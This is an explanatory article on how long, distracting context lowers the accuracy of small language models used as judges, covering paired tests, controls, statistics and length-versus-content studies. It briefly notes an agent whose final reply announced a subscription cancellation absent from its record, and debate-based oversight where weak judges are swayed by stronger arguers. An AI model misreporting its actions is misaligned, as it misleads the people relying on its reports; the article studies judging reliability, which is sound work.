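# How long distracting context affects small language models used as evaluators

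## What does it mean for a small model acting as an evaluator to be distracted?

A language model acts as an evaluator, or judge, when it assesses a piece of text, for example by deciding whether an answer is correct, which of two answers is better, or what score a summary deserves. Some developers now use small language models for this, with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because they run on a single graphics card. A small judge may do well on a short, self-contained question. In practice, though, the question often appears inside a long document, a conversation between several people, or a debate, and the surrounding text can distract the judge, meaning that it leads the judge to a wrong verdict it would not have given on the question alone.

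In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) illustrate one of their experiments with the question of who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Suppose a judge has to choose between Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, who won it, and Marie Curie, and receives the question in three versions. The correct choice is Röntgen in all three. The first version contains only the question and the two names. The second puts several pages of unrelated text before the question, such as the minutes of a council meeting about drainage. The third puts a discussion before it, in which one speaker names Röntgen, another insists on Curie, and a third sides with Curie and claims to have read it in a biography.

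If the judge picks Röntgen on the bare question but Curie after the council minutes, ignorance is a poor explanation, because the same model has just produced the right answer. The minutes have no bearing on physics, so the remaining explanations are the amount of added text and luck. With two options, a guess is right half the time, so the pattern has to hold over many questions before it means anything. A wrong answer after the discussion is harder to interpret, because the discussion is longer than the bare question, mentions both names, states a falsehood, and gives a reason to believe it. Any of these could have caused the error. "Curie" is an error only because the task was to settle the fact, and it would be the right answer if the judge had been asked to report what most of the speakers believed.

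A model given only a question has to answer from its training. Many judging tasks instead supply the answer in the input, and the part of the input from which the right answer follows is the evidence. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, exactly one passage contains the answer, and it is placed among passages from Wikipedia articles such as "Norwegian Americans" and "Scientist". These other passages are distractors, meaning text that is not needed for the answer and may lead the model away from it.

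### What a judge takes in and returns

The usual name for using a large language model (LLM) as an evaluator, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for slow, expensive human raters on open-ended questions, where no program can check a reply against a key. Their judge either compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, or scores a single answer. In a variation, the judge also gets a reference solution. Comparing every pair among *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows quickly, while single scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

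*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives the most explicit definition of a small model acting as a judge. It defines the judge as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and a student's worked solution, and returns Correct or Incorrect, or Undefined if a program cannot extract a verdict from the reply. In a separate set of tasks, the judge rates a summary or a conversation from 1 to 5. On short inputs that call for a Correct or Incorrect verdict, the best judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, agrees with the answer key nearly 90% of the time, so its accuracy is high enough for distracting text to reduce it.

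Even in a short judging task, the answer being judged can mislead the evaluator. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary mathematics problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately. When shown two candidate answers to the same problem, GPT-4 graded them wrongly, which they attributed to the influence of those answers. GPT-4 was the strongest judge they tested, which suggests that size alone does not prevent this kind of error.

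### Why developers use small judges

Cost is the plainest reason. Models read text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word, and commercial providers charge by the token. Laddha and colleagues write the bill for a commercial judge as

*C* = *N* × (α*B*<sub>in</sub> + β*B*)

where *N* is the number of items to judge, *B*<sub>in</sub> the length of the input, *B* the number of tokens the judge may write, and α and β the prices of an input and an output token. For long inputs the first term swamps the second. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 32,000-token transcript costs 6.4 cents to read, and a ten-token verdict on it costs a hundredth of a cent.

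In *Our Own Jev*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a case from the payments company PayPal, where they needed to answer three questions about each of roughly 148,000 records of programmers' sessions with an AI assistant. A frontier model cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions and took 1.77 seconds for each, which comes to roughly $1,000 and 73 hours for the whole pool. Their own judge, built in versions of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, processes 1,000 sessions in about three minutes on one graphics card, for about six cents. The comparison needs some care because they trained this judge for the task and it returns probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing any text. In addition, a script first reduces each session to the opening 200 characters of the request and a handful of facts, such as the number of turns and the types of file touched. The judge therefore never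 receives the long input, and anything the script leaves out, whether distractor or evidence, cannot affect the verdict.

Some users care about privacy as much as price. The PayPal sessions contain source code and the names of internal machines, and Weng and colleagues did not trust automatic redaction to catch everything. *aipsy-judge (2026)* makes the same argument for conversations about mental health, because the transcript never leaves the user's machine when the judge runs there. (That model has 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion active for any one token, so it exceeds the 14-billion limit.) *HARISSA (2026)* adds that a local model works offline, without network delay, and that a laptop or phone can run only a model of a few billion parameters.

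A provider can also change a hosted model without telling its users, which may make earlier verdicts impossible to reproduce. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to begin with small, open models, largely because repeating a study requires running the same model again.

### Where the long inputs come from

Retrieved documents are a common source of distracting context. Many systems answer a question by first fetching passages from a search engine or a company's files, and a judge that checks whether the answer is faithful to those passages has to read them too. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of 2,000 answer pairs for this situation, which earlier tests of judges had mostly left out. The accompanying texts run from a few tokens to nearly 10,000 and include news, medical text, dialogues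 and meetings. The smallest judge in the study has 3.8 billion parameters.

Records of software agents at work are a newer source. *trajectory-judge (2026)* covers judges of 8 billion and 14 billion parameters that check such records, some of them step by step. In one case, the agent's final reply announced the cancellation of a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. A 14-billion-parameter judge went through all six steps and approved the reply. The record may have distracted the judge from the unsupported claim, but without a short version of the same question for comparison, we can't tell whether the judge would have missed it anyway.

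Transcripts of real debates are long. The average input in *DebateBench*, a collection of 32 competitive debates with human adjudicators' scores, is 32,000 tokens. AI safety researchers also study debate as a possible way for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate, in which two models compete to convince a judge, with consultancy, in which one model tries to convince a judge that can ask it questions. The judges are language models deliberately chosen to be weaker than the ones arguing, as stand-ins for human judges, so how argument affects a weak judge is central to the method.

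### Accepting a long input and using it

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) assumes about 1.33 tokens per English word, which puts *The Great Gatsby* at some 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000. The models it lists have windows of between 200,000 and just over a million tokens. Small models usually have shorter windows, though these are still long. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, has a claimed window of 128,000 tokens, and an average DebateBench transcript would fill a quarter of it.

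A model's window size guarantees only that a debate that fits will go through without an error message. Liu and colleagues compared models with longer-window versions of the same models, on inputs short enough for both, and found almost no difference in how well they used the text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval (2025)* separates finding the evidence from reasoning from it. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the relevant text word for word from 30,000-token inputs in nearly every case, but the added length made its answers worse. Long inputs are also slower and more expensive to process, even on one's own hardware, so a small judge loses some of its price advantage on the inputs where its accuracy is most in doubt.

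After its first training, a language model only continues text. Developers then use instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing the text. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-13B replied to a follow-up question with repetitive text, while Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, gave a clear answer with three examples. Instruction tuning lets a developer turn a general model into a judge by writing "reply Correct or Incorrect". It may also make the model easier to distract, because the developer's instruction, the question, the evidence and the speakers' claims all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, and the model has to work out which of them should determine the verdict.

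### From irrelevant sentences to "context rot"

Concern about distraction predates the use of small models as judges. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. A problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire, for instance, gained a remark about Claire's father that didn't change the answer. Such additions sharply lowered the models' accuracy. A few months later, Liu and colleagues reported that models used evidence best when it was at the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. Neither study was about judges, and the models in them are now old. In June 2025, a commenter on the forum Hacker News suggested the now popular term "context rot" for the way output gets worse as a conversation fills up with distractions and dead ends. Willison (2025)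 noted the term on his blog, and a month later Chroma used it in *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models. Chroma works on retrieval, which means fetching only the passages a model needs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Four things added text can do

"Context rot" is too broad a term to be useful in an experiment. Added text can affect a judge in at least four ways, which later sections discuss in turn.

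Distracting text can simply lengthen the input, as the council minutes do in the Nobel example. Experimenters often use neutral filler for this, such as random words or one sentence repeated many times. Text can also resemble the evidence without answering the question, which makes it a hard distractor. For example, a passage about Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won a Nobel Prize in physics decades after Röntgen, shares the question's subject and much of its vocabulary. Chroma uses "distractor" only for this kind of text and calls the rest "irrelevant content", and this difference in terms can make results seem to conflict more than they do. Text can also contradict the evidence, for example by stating that Marie Curie received the first prize. Finally, speakers in the text can argue for an answer by giving reasons, citing a biography, repeating themselves and agreeing with one another.

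The writer Drew Breunig, whose list Willison (2025) shared in another post, divides the subject differently. He distinguishes poisoning (an error enters the context and later output keeps referring to it), distraction (the context grows so long that the model relies too little on its training), confusion (unneeded material lowers the quality of the answer) and clash (new material conflicts with what is already there). His scheme mostly sorts failures by what goes wrong. Sorting by what the added text contains has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can control the text directly but can only infer what went wrong inside the model.

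The four effects are hard to separate because they are nested. An argument for Curie includes the rival statement that Curie won, that statement closely resembles the evidence, and all of it takes up space. If a judge does worse on a full debate than on a bare question, the drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show which effects caused it. Some of them may not matter at all in a given task. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not (2026)* tested judges that decide whether requests and replies are safe, and for most of them completely irrelevant context barely changed performance. In one of its two sets of prompts, extra information that explained the request improved the verdicts. The remedy also depends on the cause. Cutting the council minutes would help a judge that is less accurate on long inputs, but a judge that is swayed by a confident speaker could go wrong on a transcript of three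 lines.

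## How can a test tell distraction from plain inability?

A wrong verdict on a long debate is evidence of distraction only if the judge could have settled the question without the debate. We therefore need to know how often small judges are right on short inputs. In the largest measurement of this, Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, on eight collections of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Two models acted as students and answered 32,412 questions each, so every judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. One of the students, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was also a judge. When the prompt included the reference answer, the judge only had to check whether the student's final answer matched it.

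In one setting the judge could write just ten tokens, enough for "Correct" or "Incorrect". In the other it could write up to 8,192 tokens and reason before giving its verdict. Six of the judges show the range of results:

| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.55% | 87.17% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.22% | 87.61% |
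| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.79% | 83.70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.15% | 65.53% |

Phi-4-mini comes within 1.4 points of Phi-4 with about a quarter of its parameters, but LLaMA-3.2-1B does worse than a coin toss when limited to ten tokens. Formatting explains little of this, since only 6% of its replies lacked a readable verdict. With room to reason, it reaches 65.53%, but about 68% of the students' answers were right (weighted by collection size), so always answering "Correct" would have scored higher. A distraction test on this model would therefore mostly compare one set of guesses with another.

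Raw accuracy flattered weak judges in earlier work too. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had language models grade answers to 400 trivia questions with a single word, again with reference answers in the prompt. They compared the verdicts with human ones using Scott's π, a measure that removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

π = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

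Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of verdicts on which judge and human agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if both marked answers "correct" at random, at the same average rate. Llama-3-8B agreed with the human graders on more than 80% of answers, but its π was only 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. Llama-3-70B reached 0.88. These models are now old, but newer judges still tend to say "correct" when in doubt. For the three best judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, 60 to 65% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct. A test therefore needs to include plenty of wrong answers.

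### When room to reason helps

Reasoning before the verdict helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Thirteen of the judges in the study by Laddha and colleagues could give a verdict either with or without reasoning first. On mathematics, eight of the 13 did better without it. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.01% to 85.50% on a collection of altered school arithmetic problems when it was allowed to reason. The errors clustered on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the student's plausible steps and accepted the result. This is a mild form of distraction, because the prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer.

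On general reasoning, eight of the 13 judges did better with a larger token budget. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge can match two numbers in one step, whereas resolving a pronoun takes several. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the prompt also supplied the right option for WinoGrande, so a judge could in principle have matched the labels. They tested no budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so it's unclear whether the effect grows gradually.

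Reasoning matters more when the judge has no reference answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with their "thinking" mode on and off. The judges picked the better of two replies from RewardBench, where the better one is known. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter judge improved from 77.06% to 96.08% on reasoning problems and from 60.09% to 78.78% on a set of deliberately difficult chat replies. On ordinary chat it improved only from 95.11% to 96.09%. When the same judge received a reference answer written by a stronger model, it reached 85.65% on the reasoning problems without thinking, which fits the idea that a reference answer can partly replace reasoning.

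With thinking, the smallest judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, gained about 19 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, but it still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on difficult chat and on safety.

Reasoning before a verdict can make a judge more accurate but much slower. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge with thinking on scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs, which matched GPT-5.6 run without reasoning. It took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop's graphics card, against 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B, a judge of the same size that doesn't reason first. In 63% of cases, the thinking judge reached its 4,000-token limit before giving a verdict, and the software then ended the reasoning and required an answer.

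A judge's accuracy on short inputs depends on the task, on whether it has an answer key, and on how much it may write. If a distraction test compares a quick verdict on the bare question with a reasoned verdict on the debate, the difference in accuracy could come from the reasoning alone.

### The same question, alone and in context

A paired test gives the same judge each question twice, once alone and once embedded in a longer text, with the same options, instructions, output format and reasoning budget. A question that is too hard for the judge lowers the judge's score in both versions, so its difficulty can't be mistaken for distraction.

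A question asked both alone and in context has one of four outcomes: right both times, wrong both times, right only alone, or right only in context. Jayarao and colleagues used this layout to compare thinking with non-thinking on the difficult chat replies. Both modes were right on 56.26% of items and both wrong on 17.25%. Only the thinking mode was right on 22.53%, and only the non-thinking mode on 3.96%. The averages alone, about 60% for non-thinking and 79% for thinking, would not have shown that thinking made the verdict worse on a small group of items.

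"Alone" means without the distractors. If the answer depends on a clause in a contract, the short version has to include that clause. Otherwise the judge has to answer from its training in the short version and from the text in the long one. Some questions have no short version because the entire record is evidence. For example, a judge can establish that an agent never cancelled a subscription only by reading the whole record. For such questions, an experimenter can vary the length of the record but can't remove it.

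Instructions need as much care as the question, since small judges react to their wording. Laddha and colleagues added a message that told the judge to act as a supportive teacher and give partial credit. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score fell from 86.79% to 76.59%, while Qwen3-14B's barely changed. Thakur and colleagues varied the length of the instructions from about 45 tokens to 301. The three strongest judges agreed with humans slightly more with detailed guidelines, and the others agreed less. An experimenter who adds a paragraph on how to read a debate only to the version with the debate therefore changes both the instructions and the context.

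### Controls

Neutral filler of equal length helps to separate the effect of what the speakers say from the effect of the amount of text. If the debate runs to 6,000 tokens, a third version of the prompt has 6,000 tokens of filler in the same place. The count should use the judge's own tokens, since different models divide the same text differently. (The next section describes a stricter control, masking, which keeps the model from attending to the added text.)

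The order of the options can change a verdict even without distracting text. Jayarao and colleagues ran each pair of replies in both orders. Without thinking, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict in 83.36% of cases on average, so about one verdict in six depended on which reply came first. It kept only 72.81% on the difficult chat replies. With thinking on, the average rose to 91.27%. If Röntgen is option A in the bare question and option B after the debate, this order effect will look like distraction. Running both versions in both orders removes the problem. It also allows a stricter score that counts a question as right only if the judge answers correctly in both orders. A judge that always picks the first option would then score zero, instead of the roughly half it would get from a single order.

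The positions of the question and the evidence also matter. In a short prompt, both are close to the start of the judge's reply. In a long one, the question might come 20,000 tokens before the reply, or the evidence might sit in the middle, where Liu and colleagues found that models used it worst. A test with a single layout can't distinguish trouble with long text from trouble with that layout. It should place the question before the text in some runs and after it in others, and move the evidence between the beginning, middle and end.

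Long inputs can also exceed the software's token limit, which is often set lower than the model's advertised window. The software may then cut the excess without an error message, and the judge gives a verdict without having received the end of the debate or the question. Jayarao and colleagues set the limit at 32,000 tokens, which was ample for their short pairs, but an average DebateBench transcript would fill it and leave no room for the judge's reply. Laddha and colleagues had several judges debate a verdict in ten set-ups. In three of these, the prompts plus an 8,192-token reply exceeded the window, so they halved the reply budget for those three and reported the results separately. The safest practice is to log the number of tokens that reached the model and to discard any run where that number is lower than the full input's token count.

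Truncation can affect the reasoning too. If a judge reasons longer on longer texts, it will reach its budget more often, and the software will force more verdicts from unfinished reasoning. The experimenter should report the share of forced verdicts for the bare question and for the embedded one.

### Replies without a verdict

Laddha and colleagues count replies without a readable verdict as wrong and also report how often they occur. Counting them as wrong hardly affects the results for their best judges, which gave readable replies more than 99.8% of the time. Weaker judges give unreadable replies more often. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 judge set-ups on legal decisions, and every discarded trial came from a small model, although the models it classed as small included one with 24 billion parameters.

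Extra text in the prompt can raise or lower the failure rate. For the 0.6-billion-parameter judge in the study by Jayarao and colleagues, 7.49% of replies on reasoning problems had the wrong format. Adding a scoring guide to the prompt raised the share to 16.35%. Adding five worked examples made the prompt much longer but lowered the share to zero, presumably because the examples showed the judge what a verdict looks like. A long debate might well raise the share, since it is full of people answering in other formats.

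A stricter output format might help a judge that loses track of the format without helping one that picks the wrong laureate. Reports should therefore count right, wrong and unreadable verdicts separately for each version. Researchers should also check by hand the program that extracts verdicts. Laddha and colleagues' program looks first for a verdict in a marked box and, if every other pattern fails, takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. That is reasonable for short inputs, but after a debate, a rambling reply might end by quoting a speaker who says "that is correct", and the program would record the quotation as the verdict.

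### A worked example

Consider an example with invented numbers, in which a small judge answers 400 questions with two options each. It gets 360 right when the questions stand alone and 300 right when each sits inside a debate.

| | Right in context | Wrong in context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 280 | 80 | 360 |
| Wrong alone | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, and 80 answers turned from right to wrong. Those 80 changes can't all be attributed to the debate, because some of the 360 initially right answers were lucky guesses.

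To estimate how many, assume that the judge either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the two options at random. If it knows 320 answers and guesses the other 80, it should get half of the guesses right, for a total of 320 + 40 = 360. Now suppose that the debate doesn't change what the judge knows, and that the judge guesses again on the same 80 questions. About 20 of the 40 correct guesses will turn wrong, and about 20 of the 40 wrong guesses will turn right. The table does show 20 answers turning right, but it also shows 80 turning wrong. Guessing explains only about 20 of those, which leaves about 60 errors caused by the context.

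The same reasoning works for any number of options. If the judge gets *R* of *N* questions right alone and each has *k* options, the number it knows is

*K* = (*kR* − *N*) / (*k* − 1)

and guessing again will turn about (*N* − *K*)(*k* − 1)/*k*² right answers wrong. With four options and the same 360 right answers, chance would explain only about 10 reversals, because lucky guesses are rarer.

Skipping this step and testing only the questions that the judge got right alone makes the drop look worse than it is. In the example, accuracy on those 360 questions would fall from 100% to 78%. Even a debate with no effect would lower it to about 94%, because the selected questions include all of the judge's lucky guesses and none of its unlucky ones.

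### Could the drop be chance?

McNemar's test checks whether a change in paired results is larger than luck would produce. It uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If the debate made no difference to accuracy, an answer that changed would be as likely to turn right as to turn wrong, so the two counts should be about equal. With *b* answers turning wrong and *c* turning right, the test statistic is

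(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (80 − 20)² / (80 + 20) = 36

By convention, a value above 3.84 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a value of 36 or more about twice in a billion tests.

Pairing matters most when the effect is small. Suppose instead that 12 answers turned wrong and 2 turned right, and accuracy fell from 90% to 87.5%. Comparing the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of questions would show no significant difference, but McNemar's test gives 100/14, or about 7.1, which is significant. For counts this low, an exact calculation is better than the formula. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact version for a related problem, detecting whether changes that make a model cheaper to run have also made it less accurate.

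The test would return zero if 50 answers turned wrong and 50 turned right, even though the text had changed a quarter of the verdicts, so any report should include both counts. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. Running 400 questions in two orders and three positions doesn't produce 2,400 separate pieces of evidence, so the experimenter should first combine the six runs for each question into one result.

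### What if the judge isn't guessing?

The estimate of 60 assumes that the judge either knows the answer or guesses. Thakur and colleagues used a similar model to study leniency, in which a judge applies the grading criteria with some probability and otherwise says "correct" at a fixed rate, whatever the answer. They estimated that rate at 82% for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that favors one option when guessing changes its verdict less often than one that guesses evenly. If the judge in the example picked one option in 82% of its guesses, and the right answers were evenly split between the options, guessing again would explain only about 12 of the 80 reversals. The estimate of context-induced errors would then rise to about 68.

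The judge might also be confidently mistaken, for example because its training data repeated a common error. If it never guessed, it knew all 360 answers it got right, and the context caused all 80 reversals. The 20 answers that changed from wrong to right would then need another explanation, such as a speaker who corrected the mistake.

An experimenter can check the assumption by running the bare questions twice and counting how many verdicts change. When Jayarao and colleagues added an irrelevant remark about one of the assistants volunteering at an animal shelter, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict in 89.19% of cases without thinking and 93.76% with thinking. But the software sampled the replies with some randomness, so a few verdicts would probably have changed even without the remark. *When LLMs get significantly worse* notes that answers often flip even when nobody has altered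 the model.

The number of affected questions also depends on what the debate does to the judge. It may leave the judge unsure, so that the judge guesses on questions it could otherwise answer. Half of those guesses will still be right, so 60 visible errors imply about 120 affected questions, more than a third of the 320 the judge knew. Alternatively, the debate may persuade the judge of the wrong answer. Every affected question then produces a visible error, so 60 errors mean 60 affected questions. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these two explanations, because both give 300 right answers in context.

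Answers that change from wrong to right can help show whether the debate persuaded the judge or merely confused it. A debate that persuades the judge of the wrong answer should also work on questions where the judge would otherwise have guessed. If it worked every time, all 40 lucky guesses would turn wrong and none of the unlucky ones would turn right. Subtracting 20 reversals for chance would then be a mistake, because the debate would have caused those too. In the example, 20 answers did turn right, which suggests that the debate did not affect the judge's guesses. Repeating the test with the speakers arguing for the right answer would be more decisive, because a persuasive debate should then raise accuracy above 90%, while one that merely confuses the judge should still lower it.

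The version with neutral filler shows how much of the drop comes from length. If the judge gets 345 questions right after filler as long as the debate, the extra text accounts for 15 of the 60 lost answers and the content of the debate for the other 45. This split assumes that the two effects add together, which they may not. A judge that can locate the evidence among 6,000 tokens of council minutes might still miss it more often among 6,000 tokens of argument about the same prize.

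## Does length by itself lower accuracy?

The council minutes in the Nobel example make the input longer and do nothing else. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to make a model less accurate. Du, Tian and colleagues, who tested five models for *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, concluded that it is. They report losses of 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even where a model could find all the evidence. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about looking up a fact, after a model with 1.5 billion parameters did so almost perfectly in 32,000 tokens of meaningless text. (Yinuo Liu had no part in *Lost in the Middle*.)

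### Early evidence from short inputs

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) examined this question before either study, at much shorter lengths. It used true-or-false questions that require combining two facts. For example, one paragraph might state that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, and another that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker. The model then has to say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. When irrelevant text lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 3,000, average accuracy across five models fell from 0.92 to 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5.

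One version of the experiment added no irrelevant text. It lengthened the input by repeating the two key paragraphs, about a dozen times each in the longest inputs, so the model didn't have to search for relevant text or ignore anything. Accuracy still fell with length in every model, though in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than it did with irrelevant text. Distraction is a poor explanation for that result. However, few people would write such a prompt, and its strangeness may have caused some of the drop.

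As inputs grew, some models answered "False" more often, although half the correct answers were "True", and some replied that the text didn't contain enough information. A judge with the same tendency to answer "False" would reject more answers on long inputs, whatever their quality. Asking the models to reason before answering raised accuracy, but the benefit grew with length only in GPT-4. None of the five models tested was small, and all are now old.

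Two newer studies found little effect of length on a similar scale. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items to process in one prompt and used noise to lengthen each item from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates hardly changed. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested irrelevant openings of 1 to 300 tokens and found that the damage to the correct answer's score leveled off at about 50 tokens. If length were the cause, the damage should have kept growing. Neither study rules out an effect at thousands of tokens.

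### Longer inputs with the evidence intact

Du and colleagues split short problems into evidence and question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. They put the evidence at the beginning, where earlier work suggested that models find it most easily. They used four tasks: adding three numbers from a list of 50, school arithmetic with most of the working supplied (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and writing short programs (HumanEval). In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any change to the original wording as a failure.

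Two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were small, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost with 30,000 tokens of filler added. The first column is for filler made of Paul Graham's essays. The second is for blank spaces between the evidence and the question, and the third is for blank spaces before both. The last is for hidden filler, which the next part explains.

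| Model and task | Accuracy with no filler | Essays | Spaces between | Spaces before | Hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, programs | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
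| Mistral, arithmetic | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, programs | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Each loss is relative to the score without filler from the same set of runs. The first column shows that score for the runs with essays, and in the other sets it differed by up to about six points. Du and colleagues ran every experiment once, so small differences between columns mean little.

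Llama's result on the exam questions is the clearest, because its recitation score stayed at 97% while its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so by the formula in the previous section, the share of questions it knew fell from about 51% to 19%. The description "perfect retrieval" fits other results less well. At the same length, Mistral's recitation score on exam questions fell by 28.9 points and Llama's on sums fell by 17, so a failure to find the evidence may explain part of the accuracy lost in those cases.

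Spaces also lowered accuracy, though less than essays did in every row. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it couldn't find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Moving the spaces in front of the evidence kept the input just as long but put the evidence right next to the question. This shrank Llama's drop in accuracy on sums from 48 points to 20, and Mistral's on arithmetic from 30 to 7.9. In those tasks, much of the apparent effect of length came from the distance between the evidence and the question. The move made almost no difference for Llama on exam questions.

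Two large commercial models lost much less accuracy with spaces. On exam questions at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. But a Claude model lost 67.6 points, which left it at 14.6%, well below what guessing would score. A score that low suggests the replies had the wrong format or something else went wrong with the test.

### Hiding the filler from the model

Even spaces are tokens a model has to process, so Du and colleagues used a technique called masking on the two small models to remove the filler's content. When a language model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. It gives each earlier token a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with larger weights have more influence. The model also uses each token's position number to determine how far apart two tokens are.

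Suppose the evidence takes up positions 1 to 100, the filler takes up 101 to 30,100, and the question starts at 30,101. Masking sets the score of every filler token to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight exactly zero. All the attention then goes to the evidence and the question, as in the short version. The question still starts at position 30,101, so the only difference from the short version is a jump of 30,000 in the numbering. If accuracy falls, the content of the filler can't be the cause.

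Accuracy fell by between 7.9 and 50 points. Du and colleagues took this as their strongest evidence that length does harm even without distraction. But on arithmetic, Llama lost 19.6 points when the filler was masked and only 12.3 when 30,000 tokens of essays were visible. If masking only removed distraction, the loss should have been smaller with it. The masking itself may have caused some of the loss.

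### Finding a secret code

Liu designed an experiment to check this. Each input contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The input ends by asking for the river's code, and the model has to supply the four digits. Liu built four versions of each input:

- **Short:** the statement and the question, with nothing else.
- **Neutral:** the same, surrounded by random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
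- **Competing:** the same, surrounded by statements of the same form, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.
- **Masked:** the same, with filler that the model can't attend to but that still counts toward the position numbers.

The last three have the same length and the same evidence in the same place, so any difference between them must come from the filler. Liu tested five models with between 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. Besides accuracy, the study measures a loss,

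Δ = log(*p*<sub>short</sub> / *p*<sub>c</sub>)

where *p*<sub>short</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the correct code in the short version, and *p*<sub>c</sub> the probability in one of the others. A loss of 0 means no change, and each additional unit (a nat) means that the probability has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 0.96 to 0.99 with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, depending on the kind of filler. When the same filler was masked, accuracy was only 0.48 to 0.54. Competing statements reduced accuracy to between 0.11 and 0.21 at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the typical loss was 0.004 nats with visible random numbers, 1.20 nats when Liu masked them, and 4.76 nats with competing statements. A loss of 4.76 nats means that the correct code became more than 100 times less probable.

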